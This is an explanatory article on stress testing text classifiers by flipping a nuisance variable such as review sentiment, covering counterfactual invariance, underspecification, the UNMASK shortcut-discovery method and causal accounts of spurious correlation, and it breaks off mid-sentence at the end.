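# Stress testing text models with a named nuisance variable: sentiment flips in product reviews and other counterfactual examples

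## What the test does and the ideas it rests on

Stress testing with a named nuisance variable is a way to check a machine-learning model that makes predictions from text. The tester picks a property of the text that should not affect the prediction, changes only that property, and runs the model on both versions. If the prediction changes, the model depends on something it should ignore. Researchers have used this test on models that sort product reviews and online comments, and more recently on large language models that answer medical questions.

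*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example. A shopping site lets readers mark reviews as helpful, and a model learns to predict those votes from the text. Someone edits "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" and the prediction changes.

That may be a fault. A site might use such a model to decide which new reviews to show first, before anyone has voted on them. A warning that the sole comes loose after a week can help a shopper as much as praise can, but a model that marks reviews down for being negative would rank that warning low. However, if the site's readers do find negative reviews less useful, a model that tracks sentiment reflects a real pattern in the votes. Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to judge whether such a dependence is spurious for a given use.

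### Why ordinary accuracy misses the fault

Developers usually check a model by setting aside part of the dataset before training and measuring accuracy on that part afterwards. But Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that these held-out data tend to contain the same biases as the training data.

An example shows how much this can hide. Suppose that 70% of the negative reviews in the collected data count as helpful, but only 30% of the positive ones do. A model that uses only sentiment, calling every negative review helpful and every positive one unhelpful, is right 70% of the time on both the training and held-out reviews. On a site where 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones count as helpful, the same model is right only 20% of the time.

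Veitch and colleagues used these proportions in an experiment with Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, taking the star rating as the measure of sentiment. They trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on reviews with the 70/30 split and measured its accuracy on test sets with other splits. Accuracy fell steeply as the association moved away from its training value, and at the 80/20 end the model did worse than chance. Testing only on reviews with the training proportions would not have revealed this drop. The researchers created the association by making the number of votes a review needed to count as "helpful" depend on its star rating, so the size of the drop reflects their design and is little evidence of how Amazon's readers vote.

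Another limit of held-out accuracy is underspecification, described by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The same training procedure can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data, and which one it produces depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed (the number that fixes the model's starting values and the order of its training examples). *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes fifty image classifiers that differed only in their seed. The classifiers performed almost identically on ordinary images, but on blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted images, the spread between them was on some tests orders of magnitude larger. D'Amour and Heller also report that, in text models built on BERT, the seed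 affected how heavily a model relied on correlations involving gender, such as the one between gender and occupation. So even a developer who knows the data well cannot infer from held-out accuracy whether a particular model relies on sentiment.

Searching the training data for suspicious associations helps to find candidates, but it doesn't show whether a model relies on them. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied this question in natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. In MNLI, a large dataset for this task, the odds of a "contradiction" label are nearly three times as high when the word "never" appears. To find out whether models use such patterns, they had a language model edit them out of the texts while preserving the relation between the sentences, and measured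 how far the predictions shifted. BERT relied on nine of ten such patterns, while RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT trained on the same data, relied on six.

### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues, in work they first circulated in 2020, sort stress tests into three kinds.

A stratified evaluation splits an ordinary test set by some property and compares accuracy across the parts. For the helpfulness model, this means comparing accuracy on positive and negative reviews. The same research group compared the accuracy of skin-condition classifiers across patients with different estimated skin types.

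In a shifted evaluation, the tester measures accuracy on data that differ from the training data in a known way. The group's medical example is a model for diagnosing eye disease that is tested on images from a type of camera absent from its training data. A model trained on shoe reviews could likewise be tested on book reviews, or on the reversed split between sentiment and votes in the Amazon experiment.

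Contrastive evaluation works on single examples. The tester builds matched sets, each containing an input and one or more altered versions of it, and checks whether the alteration changes the model's output in a way it should not. The paired test that flips a review's sentiment is one example, with matched sets such as "Great shoes!" and "Bad shoes!"

The tester compares the model's predictions for two versions of a review and doesn't need to know whether real readers found the review helpful, which is why Ribeiro and colleagues recommend such tests for unlabelled text. The test doesn't measure accuracy, so a model can pass even if it is wrong about both versions.

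The paired test isolates the effect of sentiment better than a stratified evaluation does. If the helpfulness model does worse on negative reviews than on positive ones, the cause might be sentiment, but negative reviews might also be shorter, more sarcastic, or about cheaper shoes. Two versions of one review share the product, the writer and the details, so a changed prediction points to sentiment, provided that nothing else differs between them. That condition is hard to meet. The paired test also needs a version that no customer wrote, while a stratified evaluation can run entirely on real customer reviews.

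### Text, label and nuisance variable

X is the text the model takes as input. Y is the label it should predict, which here is whether readers vote the review helpful. Z is the nuisance variable, a named property that should not affect the prediction. Here, Z is sentiment. The model is a function f, so f(X) is its prediction for X.

The test concerns an intervention on Z, which means setting Z's value from outside and leaving everything that does not depend on it unchanged. If we sort reviews into positive and negative, we only observe Z, and the two groups will differ in much besides sentiment because different people wrote them about different shoes. Intervening on Z would mean taking one customer with one pair of shoes and changing only that customer's sentiment.

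X(z) denotes the text that the customer would have written had Z been z, with all else the same. X(positive) and X(negative) are two versions of one review and form a counterfactual pair. Statisticians call such quantities potential outcomes. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin later extended it to data not collected in experiments.

X(z) depends on how a text comes about, so producing it can take more than swapping a few words. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that predicts a diagnosis from doctors' notes. The nuisance variable is the hospital, since each hospital has its own writing style. X(z) is the note as it would have read if the patient, with the same condition, had been at hospital z. The hospital's influence isn't confined to any single word, so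 an editor would have to know hospital z's style to produce the text.

If a customer liked a pair of shoes and wrote a positive review, the dataset contains X(positive), but X(negative) was never written. In 1986, the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference: nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same unit. We can't see how the same patient would fare both with and without a drug, or how the same review would read with both positive and negative sentiment.

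This problem is milder in a stress test than in medicine. A doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, but a tester can run the same model on as many texts as they like. Computing f(X(positive)) and f(X(negative)) is easy given both texts, but the tester has only one and must supply a stand-in for the other. Exact pairs are available when the experimenter has created Z artificially. Veitch and colleagues did this in one experiment by attaching a meaningless string of letters to common words such as "the", with one string for each value of Z. Swapping the strings gives the exact counterpart of a text, but no equivalent swap exists for sentiment.

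### How sentiment and votes come to be associated

A model can learn to use sentiment to predict helpfulness even if sentiment has no effect on helpfulness, because two things can be correlated in a dataset without either affecting the other. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, imagines restaurant reviewers who like pizza and dislike sushi. In their reviews, the word "pizza" predicts a positive verdict. Changing "pizza" to another subject in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the verdict positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative. A model trained on these reviews can learn to use both "pizza" and "amazing", since both carry information about the label.

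Associations like the "pizza" one can come from confounding, in which a third variable influences both Y and Z. For example, on a site that sells books and clothing, people who review books may be more positive than people who review clothes, and book buyers may also be more likely to click "helpful". Product type then influences both sentiment and votes, so positive reviews get more helpful votes across the site as a whole, even if no reader considers sentiment when voting.

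Selection produces an association between Y and Z, without any common cause, when both influence which examples enter the data. Veitch and colleagues give the example of film reviews, where the model should predict the star rating (Y) and the film's genre (Z) is the nuisance variable. Suppose the dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies attract that many, but a horror film does so only if it is excellent. Because the dataset excludes mediocre horror films, it associates horror with high ratings, even if horror films are no better than others overall.

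Either way, words that reveal Z help predict Y, so the model learns to use them. They stay useful as long as the mix of products or the rule for inclusion stays the same. Sentiment can also affect votes directly or indirectly, for instance if an enthusiastic customer writes a longer and more detailed review and readers value the detail. A model that ignored everything sentiment affects would then lose useful information, so it matters which of these mechanisms produced an association.

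### From practice to a formal account

The term "stress test" comes from engineering, where it means running a system beyond its normal capacity to find weaknesses. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) applied the term to language models in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. In one test, they added the words "and true is true" to the second sentence of every pair, which doesn't affect whether it follows from the first. The model that had done best on the original data fell from 74.2% accuracy to 47.2%, on a task where guessing gives 33%. Two years later, Ribeiro and colleagues released CheckList, a method and software tool for writing behavioural tests in bulk. It includes pass-or-fail examples, edits that should push a prediction in a known direction, and "invariance tests", in which an edit should not change the prediction. One invariance test replaced place names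 in tweets about airlines. Google's commercial sentiment model changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases, and four other models did so in 6.4% to 14.8%.

Many testers found faults this way without any theory. But Veitch and colleagues noted that nobody could say in general how passing such a test relates to accuracy, or how to build a model that passes when good altered texts are hard to produce, as they are for sentiment. They gave a formal account of what the tests measure, in which the original and edited reviews are an attempt to produce a pair X(z) and X(z'). The ideal behind the test is counterfactual invariance, which means that the model gives the same prediction for both members of every such pair. From this definition they derived statistical patterns that an invariant model must show on ordinary, unedited reviews. The patterns depend on whether the text causes the label or the label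 affects the text.

Feder and colleagues interpret an invariance test as a change to Z and contrast it with a sensitivity test, which makes the smallest change that should alter the true label Y. Each test can catch failures that the other misses. For example, a model that returned "helpful" for every review would pass any invariance test but fail a sensitivity test.

Paired tests have since become common for large language models. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) turns the requirement into a training objective, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the demographic information they express. But test results are still hard to interpret. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that the model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased a sentence in each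 question, it changed 14.1%. Most of the apparent effect of gender could therefore come from the model's sensitivity to rewording of any kind.

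## Choosing the nuisance variable

Whether sentiment is a nuisance depends on the task, not on the wording of the review. A tester who names sentiment as Z is judging that the right answer would stay the same if the writer had reached the opposite verdict. Veitch and colleagues add that a film's genre may be a reasonable clue to a reviewer's opinion in one application but not in another.

### One flip, three tasks

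Suppose an editor changes "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" and a tester runs three models on both versions. The right result is different for each model.

| What the model predicts | What the prediction should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product category | Stay the same | Both versions are about shoes |
| Star rating | Change | The stars record the verdict, which the edit reversed |
| Helpfulness votes | Arguably stay the same | Both versions give a shopper equally little information |

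Few people would dispute the first two rows. A model would be wrong if it moved the shoes to another category or predicted five stars for both versions. Helpfulness is open to dispute because the right result depends on whether the site wants to forecast votes or show useful warnings first.

Veitch and colleagues used the star ratings of Amazon reviews as the label in their experiment with artificial letter strings. In their experiments on helpfulness and on whether a product has the tag "Clothing", they used the ratings as a proxy for sentiment, the nuisance variable.

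### What it means to change only the sentiment

The sentiment of "Great shoes!" is easy to flip because the review only gives a verdict. "The sole came off in a week" has no word of praise or blame, but any shopper will read it as a complaint. Its words convey both the content and the sentiment, so it is unclear how to make the sentiment positive while holding the content fixed.

Suppose an editor has to make a negative shoe review positive, and the review says "The sole came off in a week." Replacing that sentence with "The sole is still firmly attached after a year" changes the facts. "The sole came off in a week, but I love these shoes" keeps the facts but reads oddly. If the editor changes only the adjectives elsewhere, the review praises the shoes and also reports that they fell apart.

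X(positive) is the review the customer would have written if their sentiment had been positive, but this definition doesn't specify why it would have been. The customer might have been happier because the shoes lasted, because the seller refunded the money, or because the customer was more forgiving. Each reason would have led to a different review.

Epidemiologists have argued about a similar problem. In a 2016 article, Miguel Hernán asked whether water kills. The question is too vague to answer unless it specifies how much water and from where. A swig of fresh water is normally harmless, but in 1854 a swig from the Broad Street pump in London could cause cholera. Hernán advised specifying the treatment in more detail until no meaningful vagueness remains.

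Obesity is a harder case. Hernán and Sarah Taubman had argued earlier that its effect on mortality is ill defined, because people can lose weight through exercise or liposuction, and the two may affect survival differently. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, object that this standard would stop epidemiologists from treating obesity or high blood pressure as causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl objected on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2015) that an effect doesn't depend on how anyone intervenes, although researchers must allow for the side effects of practical interventions when they estimate it. He developed the argument in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, where he treats manipulation as only a convenient way to learn about causes that exist without it.

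Pearl's argument supports the idea of changing only a review's sentiment, even if a language model makes a faulty edit by also correcting the spelling. But it doesn't settle whether the lost sole belongs to the sentiment or to the content. A philosophical article, *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice*, distinguishes two reasons an intervention can seem ill defined: the effect of interest may itself be ill defined, or the intervention may be a poor way to identify that effect. Sentiment flips can have both problems. A better editor would make fewer unwanted changes, but someone would still have to decide what counts as sentiment.

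*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to rewrite texts and measures how reward models, which score a language model's answers, respond to properties such as sentiment. In reply to Hernán, the paper accepts that some ambiguity is unavoidable but argues that a written instruction can specify the intended change as clearly as ordinary language allows. For example, adding "providing additional relevant information or clarification" makes "Rewrite this response to be more helpful" more specific. The paper recommends reading the rewrites and revising the instruction until the rewrites change the intended property.

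Examples from Reber and colleagues show how much can remain undecided about what a sentiment flip should change. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to turn negative film reviews into positive ones. One reviewer had given a film "a 2 instead of a 1" out of kindness and called it the worst movie. In the rewrite it is the best movie, but the score is still 2. Another reviewer attacked people who say the acting is great. In the rewrite, the reviewer attacks people who say it is terrible, so the opinions of third parties changed along with the reviewer's. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the quality of such rewrites, though they find it fairly easy to judge by reading them.

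A written instruction specifies what to change more clearly than the single word "sentiment". In a stress test, the instruction is in effect part of the definition of the nuisance variable Z. "Reverse the writer's opinion but keep every reported event" and "make the review positive" are different interventions, and a model could pass one test and fail the other.

Flipping a review's sentiment can change its facts as well as its tone, and how much this matters depends on the label. If the label is product category, an editor can replace a shoe sole that fell off with one that lasted a year, because both versions are still about shoes. If the label is helpfulness, the same edit replaces a warning about a defect with a report of durability. Readers might find one more helpful than the other, so a changed prediction would not show that the model had reacted to tone. The helpfulness test therefore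 needs a narrower definition of sentiment, which is harder to apply to a review made up mostly of facts.

### When a word predicts the label

A tester might try to avoid these judgements by looking for words that predict the label in the data. In *Competency Problems* (2021), Matt Gardner and colleagues counted a word as spuriously correlated with a label if the word on its own gives any information about the label, because context can reverse what a word contributes, as in "far from amazing". A model that relies on the word alone will fail where such reversals are common. They concluded that all correlations between single words and labels in a language-understanding task are spurious, and that a good dataset should not contain them.

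By this criterion, "pizza" and "amazing" have the same status if both predict positive restaurant reviews. Eisenstein disagrees. He argues that a feature can be informative about the label even if changing the feature would not change the label, and he uses a toy grammar to show that the reverse is also possible.

Each sentence in the grammar has a subject, a verb phrase and an adjective, as in "The pizza was delicious". The verdict depends only on the verb phrase and the adjective. The subject is pizza or sushi, and a number α between −1 and 1 sets how it correlates with the verdict. Pizza–positive and sushi–negative each have probability (1 + α)/4, while pizza–negative and sushi–positive each have probability (1 − α)/4, so the fraction of pizza sentences that are positive is (1 + α)/2. With α = 0.6, 80% of pizza sentences are positive but only 20% of sushi sentences are. "Pizza" is then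 a strong clue to the verdict, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change the verdict of any sentence.

The reverse case comes from negation. Suppose that the following four endings are equally common:

- "was delicious" (positive)
- "wasn't disappointing" (positive)
- "was disappointing" (negative)
- "wasn't delicious" (negative)

Every word, including "delicious", appears once with each verdict, so no single word predicts the verdict on its own. But changing "delicious" to "disappointing" always reverses the verdict. Nothing in this dataset is spurious by Gardner and colleagues' criterion, but a tester would be wrong to conclude that the adjective doesn't matter.

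Such a balance is also very unlikely. Let β₊ be the share of positive verdicts that use a plain verb and a positive adjective, and β₋ the share of negative verdicts that use a plain verb and a negative adjective. The verb phrase is uninformative only if β₊ = β₋, and the adjective only if β₊ = 1 − β₋. Both conditions hold only when each share is one half. People normally write "was delicious" far more often than "wasn't disappointing", so adjectives predict verdicts in almost any collection of reviews, even one collected without bias. A larger grammar adds more such conditions, which makes datasets with no informative words extremely rare.

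Eisenstein concludes that informativeness is necessary for a spurious correlation but not sufficient. He wants researchers to focus on features that predict the label even though, on a plausible account of the task, changing them would not change the label. These correlations are also the most likely to fail on new data. For example, a different group of diners may prefer sushi, but "delicious" will probably still be praise. His approach still addresses part of Gardner and colleagues' concern, since the frequency of negation can also vary between groups of writers.

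He points out that his own account gives no reason to prefer a model that learns from adjectives over one that learns from negation, although researchers became interested in spurious correlations partly because models treated negation as a sign of contradiction. More generally, he argues that any useful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the task.

In shoe reviews, a correlation between sentiment and helpful votes doesn't make sentiment a nuisance variable, and sentiment may be relevant even if the two are uncorrelated.

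### Searching for nuisance variables automatically

Even with a good choice of Z, the test covers only what someone thought to name. A tester who suspects sentiment may never learn that the helpfulness model also favours reviews with exclamation marks. Ravuru and Srivastava built UNMASK, the system used in their study of natural language inference, to automate the search for such variables.

GPT-4o received 5,000 examples from MNLI, balanced across the three labels, in small batches with the labels removed. It proposed surface patterns that recurred in the examples but weren't logically required by the task. For each pattern, it also wrote a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. One line checks whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never", and another checks whether the two sentences share more than two words.

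This step produced 625 candidate patterns. Removing those with nearly identical descriptions left 395. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each line of code matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote those that didn't. After this check 301 remained, and merging similar patterns that picked out largely the same examples left 172.

The researchers then tested each pattern for an association with a label. They required the odds of the label to be at least 1.5 times as high when the pattern was present. After a correction for the number of tests, the association also had to be statistically significant when tested on 70% of the examples and again on the 30% they had set aside. They removed patterns that occurred in nearly every example of a label or predicted it too weakly, and grouped those that tended to occur together. They then kept the ten that scored highest on strength,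 frequency and precision. They chose the number ten themselves, so it is not an estimate of how many shortcuts MNLI contains.

The earlier steps of UNMASK used only the dataset. To find out whether a trained model used a pattern, the researchers first looked at examples where the pattern pointed to the wrong label, such as a second sentence that contains "not" but doesn't contradict the first. All ten patterns misled both BERT and RoBERTa often enough to go on to the final step.

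In that step, GPT-4o edited the pattern out of the text while trying to keep the correct label. The pattern's code checked that the edit had removed it, and Qwen3-32B judged the label of the new text without seeing the original label. If either check failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. The researchers counted the model as using a pattern if removing it lowered the model's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the difference was statistically significant.

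By this standard, BERT used nine patterns, including all six that RoBERTa used. Word overlap between the sentences had the largest effects. Removing it lowered the probability of "follows from the first" by 11 to 15 points, depending on how the code measured overlap. The three patterns that only BERT used all combined a cue in the first sentence with an absolute word, such as "no" or "always", in the second.

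The pattern that failed for both models had the strongest association with its label of all ten. It paired a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second, which made the odds of a contradiction ten times as high. Ravuru and Srivastava take its failure as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model. But they had only 27 usable pairs for this pattern, and its average effect was 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 points for ordinary negation words, which passed with 421 pairs. With so few pairs, the test may have missed a real effect of the pattern on the models.

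These results also depend on the edits preserving the correct label. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 did, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI and 49 of the 50 from CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity. The MNLI failures were borderline cases in which the edit softened or narrowed the original, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". The edits also often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes.

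On CivilComments, UNMASK reduced 1,695 candidates to ten patterns, and both models used all of them. Six contained names of social groups, such as religions or races, and together these covered all of the eight identities that annotators had marked in the dataset except "male" and "female". The search can therefore uncover concerns that people previously had to name by hand. A simpler method that listed the ten single words most strongly associated with toxicity found only insults. When the researchers retrained BERT's final layer on data balanced across the patterns, its accuracy on the group where it was least accurate rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work that used hand-labelled groups.

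However, the pattern with the largest effect was a list of derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic, so it is reasonable for a toxicity model's output to depend on them. UNMASK measured this dependence, but someone who knows the task still has to decide whether it is a fault.

The search also relies on GPT-4o instead of the tester to propose patterns. When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the discovery steps with gpt-oss-120b, an open model, it proposed nine of GPT-4o's ten patterns. Much of the result therefore doesn't depend on which of these two models proposes the patterns, although both come from OpenAI and may miss the same ones.

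### Why UNMASK found no sentiment words

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied UNMASK to BERT models that predict whether a film review is positive, using full reviews from IMDB and single sentences from SST-2. On each dataset, the search found ten patterns, made up almost entirely of lists of evaluative words such as "stupid", "crap" and "terrible". Text matching a pattern had about five times the odds of carrying the associated label. Eight patterns on IMDB and five on SST-2 had enough examples to test, and BERT used none of them. Removing the words changed its predicted probability by an average of 0.67 points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST-2.

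Ravuru and Srivastava give two explanations for this that don't fit together well. The first is that sentiment words correlate with the label because they express what the task measures, which would make them signal and not a shortcut. The second is that the models have learned to ignore these word-level correlations. But if the first is right, a model that relied on these words should react when they disappear, as the toxicity models did with insults.

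A simpler explanation is that the edits removed the listed words but kept the sentiment. If a review loses "terrible" but still condemns the film, BERT can recognise that from the remaining text. IMDB reviews average 231 tokens (words or parts of words), so many other clues remain. SST-2 sentences average only 19, so the replacement wording probably expressed the sentiment in those.

By contrast, a sentiment flip changes the verdict and is meant to keep everything else the same. BERT classifies 92% of IMDB reviews correctly, so it clearly responds to sentiment in some form, and the result doesn't suggest that it would ignore a flip. The result does suggest that a list of words is a poor substitute for sentiment, and that an editor who only swaps listed adjectives may leave much of the original verdict in place. The evidence comes from one training run of one type of model, and the human audit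 included no sentiment edits.

### Patterns in reward-model data

The researchers also ran the discovery and statistical steps on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models that contains prompts with answers marked as chosen or rejected. UNMASK searched each of the benchmark's six parts for patterns that separate chosen answers from rejected ones.

In the Focus part, answers of more than 300 words had about six times the odds of being rejected, as did answers with more than three bullet points. In Safety, answers that refused a request for personal information had 161 times the odds of being chosen. Answers were also more likely to be chosen if they contained the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" in Math, or section headings in Factuality. In Ties, answers much longer than the prompt tended to be rejected. The search also picked up the names of the Harry Potter houses in Ties,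 which Ravuru and Srivastava attribute to the topics of particular questions. In the remaining part, Precise_IF, none of the 95 candidates passed.

Ravuru and Srivastava describe these findings as known biases of reward models, but they didn't test any reward model for them. The patterns describe the benchmark, and a model might use all or none of them. People often complain that reward models favour long answers, but the length pattern in Focus runs the other way, with long answers mostly rejected. Some patterns also aren't plausible nuisance variables. Refusing to reveal someone's personal information may be what makes an answer better, while the word "sorry" in the refusal probably isn't.

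Writing every pattern as code makes UNMASK's search repeatable but limits what it can find. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that topic, style and other properties that depend on meaning cannot be written this way. On shoe reviews, the system could find that reviews containing "terrible" get fewer helpful votes. It could not propose sentiment itself as Z, and no list of negative words would match "The sole came off in a week".

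## How the nuisance variable affects the text

A customer's sentiment can change a review's length, its level of detail and the events it mentions, as well as its adjectives. Veitch and colleagues therefore define what the test requires in terms of whole texts and name no words. By their Definition 1.1, counterfactual invariance to Z requires a model f to satisfy, whichever z and z′ we pick,

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) almost everywhere.

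Here z and z′ are any two values of Z, such as positive and negative. X(z) and X(z′) are a counterfactual pair, and f(X(z)) and f(X(z′)) are the model's predictions for them. "Almost everywhere" permits exceptions only with probability zero, so a model whose prediction changes for one review in a million is not counterfactually invariant, though a tester with a thousand pairs would probably not find such a review.

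The equality must hold for each pair, not just on average. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, compare it with a weaker requirement, that predictions have the same distribution whichever value Z takes. A model could change half of its predictions from "helpful" to "unhelpful" when the sentiment flips, and the other half from "unhelpful" to "helpful". It would label 50% of reviews helpful under either sentiment, so it would meet the weaker requirement even though every prediction changed.

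Fawkes and Evans also show that Definition 1.1 is equivalent to counterfactual fairness, a 2017 proposal that a decision about a person should be the same as it would have been if the person were of another race or gender. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to reward models, where the text is a prompt and its answer, and Z can be the answer's length.

### Dividing the text by cause

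Veitch and colleagues split the text into three parts according to their causal links with Z and Y:

- The unaffected part, X_Z^⊥, would have been the same under any value of Z.
- The part tied only to Z, X_Y^⊥, changes with Z but has no causal link to the label.
- The shared part, X_{Y∧Z}, changes with Z and also has a causal link to the label.

Some invented fragments show how the split might look in two tasks.

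| Part of the text | Predicting helpfulness votes (Z is sentiment) | Predicting a film's star rating (Z is genre) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | "I wear a size 9" | "I loved every minute" |
| Tied only to Z | An exclamation mark that readers ignore | "The zombies arrive by train" |
| Shared | Extra detail from an enthusiastic customer | "It never once scared me" |

Anything in the text that would have been different under another sentiment belongs to one of the two parts that Z affects, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The tester therefore doesn't have to list everything that sentiment affects, which would mean going through every topic, tone and habit of style and still missing some.

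The affected and unaffected parts of a text don't have to be words or phrases. Fawkes and Evans give a numerical example that carries over to text. If flipping the sentiment always added exactly two words, the word count would change, but whether it was odd or even would not. That property would belong to the unaffected part, so a model could use it and remain invariant to the flip.

The split depends on what changing Z means. Feder and colleagues consider an editor who converts a text from American to British English. The editor should clearly change "colors" to "colours", but whether to change "congress" to "parliament" depends on whether the writer's country influences what the text is about or only its spelling.

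In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) describe Bob, a hypothetical Black defendant, and ask which possible world counts as the one where he is White. He might have been born to White parents, or the change might lie further back, and he might or might not have grown up in the same neighbourhood. They leave the question open, and it also applies to the shoe review with the lost sole.

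### What an invariant model can use

Lemma 3.1 of Veitch and colleagues connects the split to the definition. It states that if Z is discrete, the text determines a variable X_Z^⊥ such that a model is counterfactually invariant if and only if its prediction depends on X_Z^⊥ alone. We may not know how to compute this variable from the text. Z is discrete if it takes separate values, such as positive and negative or one to five stars, but X_Z^⊥ can also exist when Z is not discrete.

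So "the part of the text that Z does not affect" is well defined, even if nobody can identify it in a given review. The lemma also turns a requirement on pairs of texts, where only one text in each pair exists, into a limit on the information a model may use.

The proof defines X_Z^⊥ as the information that a text shares with its counterfactual pair. Suppose a reader sees the positive and negative versions of a review but doesn't know which one the customer wrote. The reader can tell that the review is about shoes, but not whether the customer was pleased, so X_Z^⊥ includes the product but not the verdict. If customers on a site only ever write "Great shoes!", "Bad shoes!", "Great boots!" or "Bad boots!", and a flip changes only the adjective, then X_Z^⊥ is the noun. An invariant model may treat shoes and boots differently, but must ignore the adjective.

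The lemma does not show how to find X_Z^⊥. Jiang and Veitch (2022) point out in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* that even a researcher who knows Z for every text cannot learn the split exactly, because it depends on causes and ordinary data show only associations. The lemma also does not guarantee that X_Z^⊥ contains anything useful. Fawkes and Evans show that it can contain no information, which leaves only models that give every text the same prediction.

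To make the parts easier to separate, Jiang and Veitch add the assumption that the unaffected part has no influence on the rest. They have in mind images in which one can change the object without changing the background. The assumption fits reviews less well, because the product influences the words people use to express their verdict, such as "comfortable" for shoes and "gripping" for novels.

### When the text influences the label

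Veitch and colleagues draw one causal graph for prediction in the causal direction and another for the anti-causal direction. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second.

Helpfulness votes are an example of the causal direction, since readers vote after reading the review. Arrows run from sentiment to the shared part of the text and to the part tied only to sentiment. The shared part and the part sentiment doesn't affect both have arrows to the votes. There is no direct arrow from sentiment to votes, which makes sense if readers learn the customer's opinion only from the text. A star rating displayed beside the review would add a direct arrow.

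Sentiment and votes can be associated along three routes in this graph. One goes through the text, because enthusiastic customers write longer reviews and readers find longer reviews more helpful. In a made-up example, half of the customers are enthusiastic. In each half, 20% would write a long review whatever their sentiment, 20% would write a short one whatever their sentiment, and 60% would write a long one only if they were enthusiastic. Readers find 90% of long reviews and 30% of short ones helpful, regardless of sentiment. Positive reviews are then long 80% of the time and negative ones 20% of the time, so readers find 78% of positive reviews helpful but only 42% of negative ones.

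Confounding can also link sentiment and votes, as in the example of the site that sells books and clothing. Product type affects both, so they are associated even if nothing in the wording of the reviews connects them.

The remaining route is selection, in which arrows run from both sentiment and votes to a variable that records whether a review enters the dataset. For example, a site might delete negative reviews unless readers have marked them as helpful, so every negative review left in the data would be one marked as helpful.

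Exclamation marks that readers ignore lie on none of these routes, but they help to predict votes because they reveal the sentiment.

### When the label influences the text

With film reviews, the label comes before the text. The reviewer has a star rating in mind (Y), the film has a genre (Z), and both influence what the reviewer writes. In the causal diagram, arrows run from the rating to the part of the text unaffected by genre, from the genre to the part tied only to genre, and from both to the shared part.

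The shared part no longer creates an association between Y and Z, because both arrows point into it. Horror films and romantic comedies could have the same average rating even if every review depended on both rating and genre. Any association between Y and Z has to come from confounding or selection. Confounding could arise if the data came from two websites, one with generous reviewers who mostly watch comedies and one with harsh reviewers who mostly watch horror.

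An example of selection is a rule that keeps only films with at least 100 reviews. Suppose there are 100 romantic comedies and 100 horror films, and half of each are good. If all the comedies reach 100 reviews but only the good horror films do, the dataset contains 100 comedies, half of them good, and 50 horror films, all good. A model trained on these reviews can learn to associate zombies with high ratings.

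In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) add the possibility that the label directly influences the nuisance variable. They find that you generally can't distinguish this from confounding or selection from data alone, so someone who knows how the data arose has to specify which one applies.

It can also be unclear whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, suggest asking which came first and whether people produced the other in response to it. By this rule, a product's category is a cause of the review text, and helpfulness votes are an effect of it. Jin and colleagues class review sentiment as a cause too, since the reviewer's opinion leads them to write the review. But the same kind of label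 can be a cause or an effect, depending on how it was collected. An intention label is a cause of the text if writers state their intention before writing, but an effect if strangers guess it from the text. Eisenstein notes that many language tasks allow both readings.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to determine whether each review led to its rating or the rating led to the review. They scored the sentiment of every sentence and compared the star rating with two averages. If the rating was closer to the average over all sentences, they inferred that the customer had weighed the points in the review before choosing a rating. If it was closer to the average of the most extreme sentence and the last one, they inferred that the rating came first and the customer wrote the review to justify it. The second inference relies on a finding from psychology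 that people's quick judgements of an experience depend mostly on its peak and its end.

Of 2,582 Amazon reviews with at least five sentences, 54% fell into the text-first group and 46% into the rating-first group. For app reviews, the split was 39% to 61%. These figures are weak evidence about any particular review, because nobody asked the customers how they chose their ratings, and a rating can be closer to one average by chance. But they are a reason not to assume that every star rating in a dataset fits the anti-causal graph.

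### Purely spurious associations

Veitch and colleagues call the association between Y and Z purely spurious if

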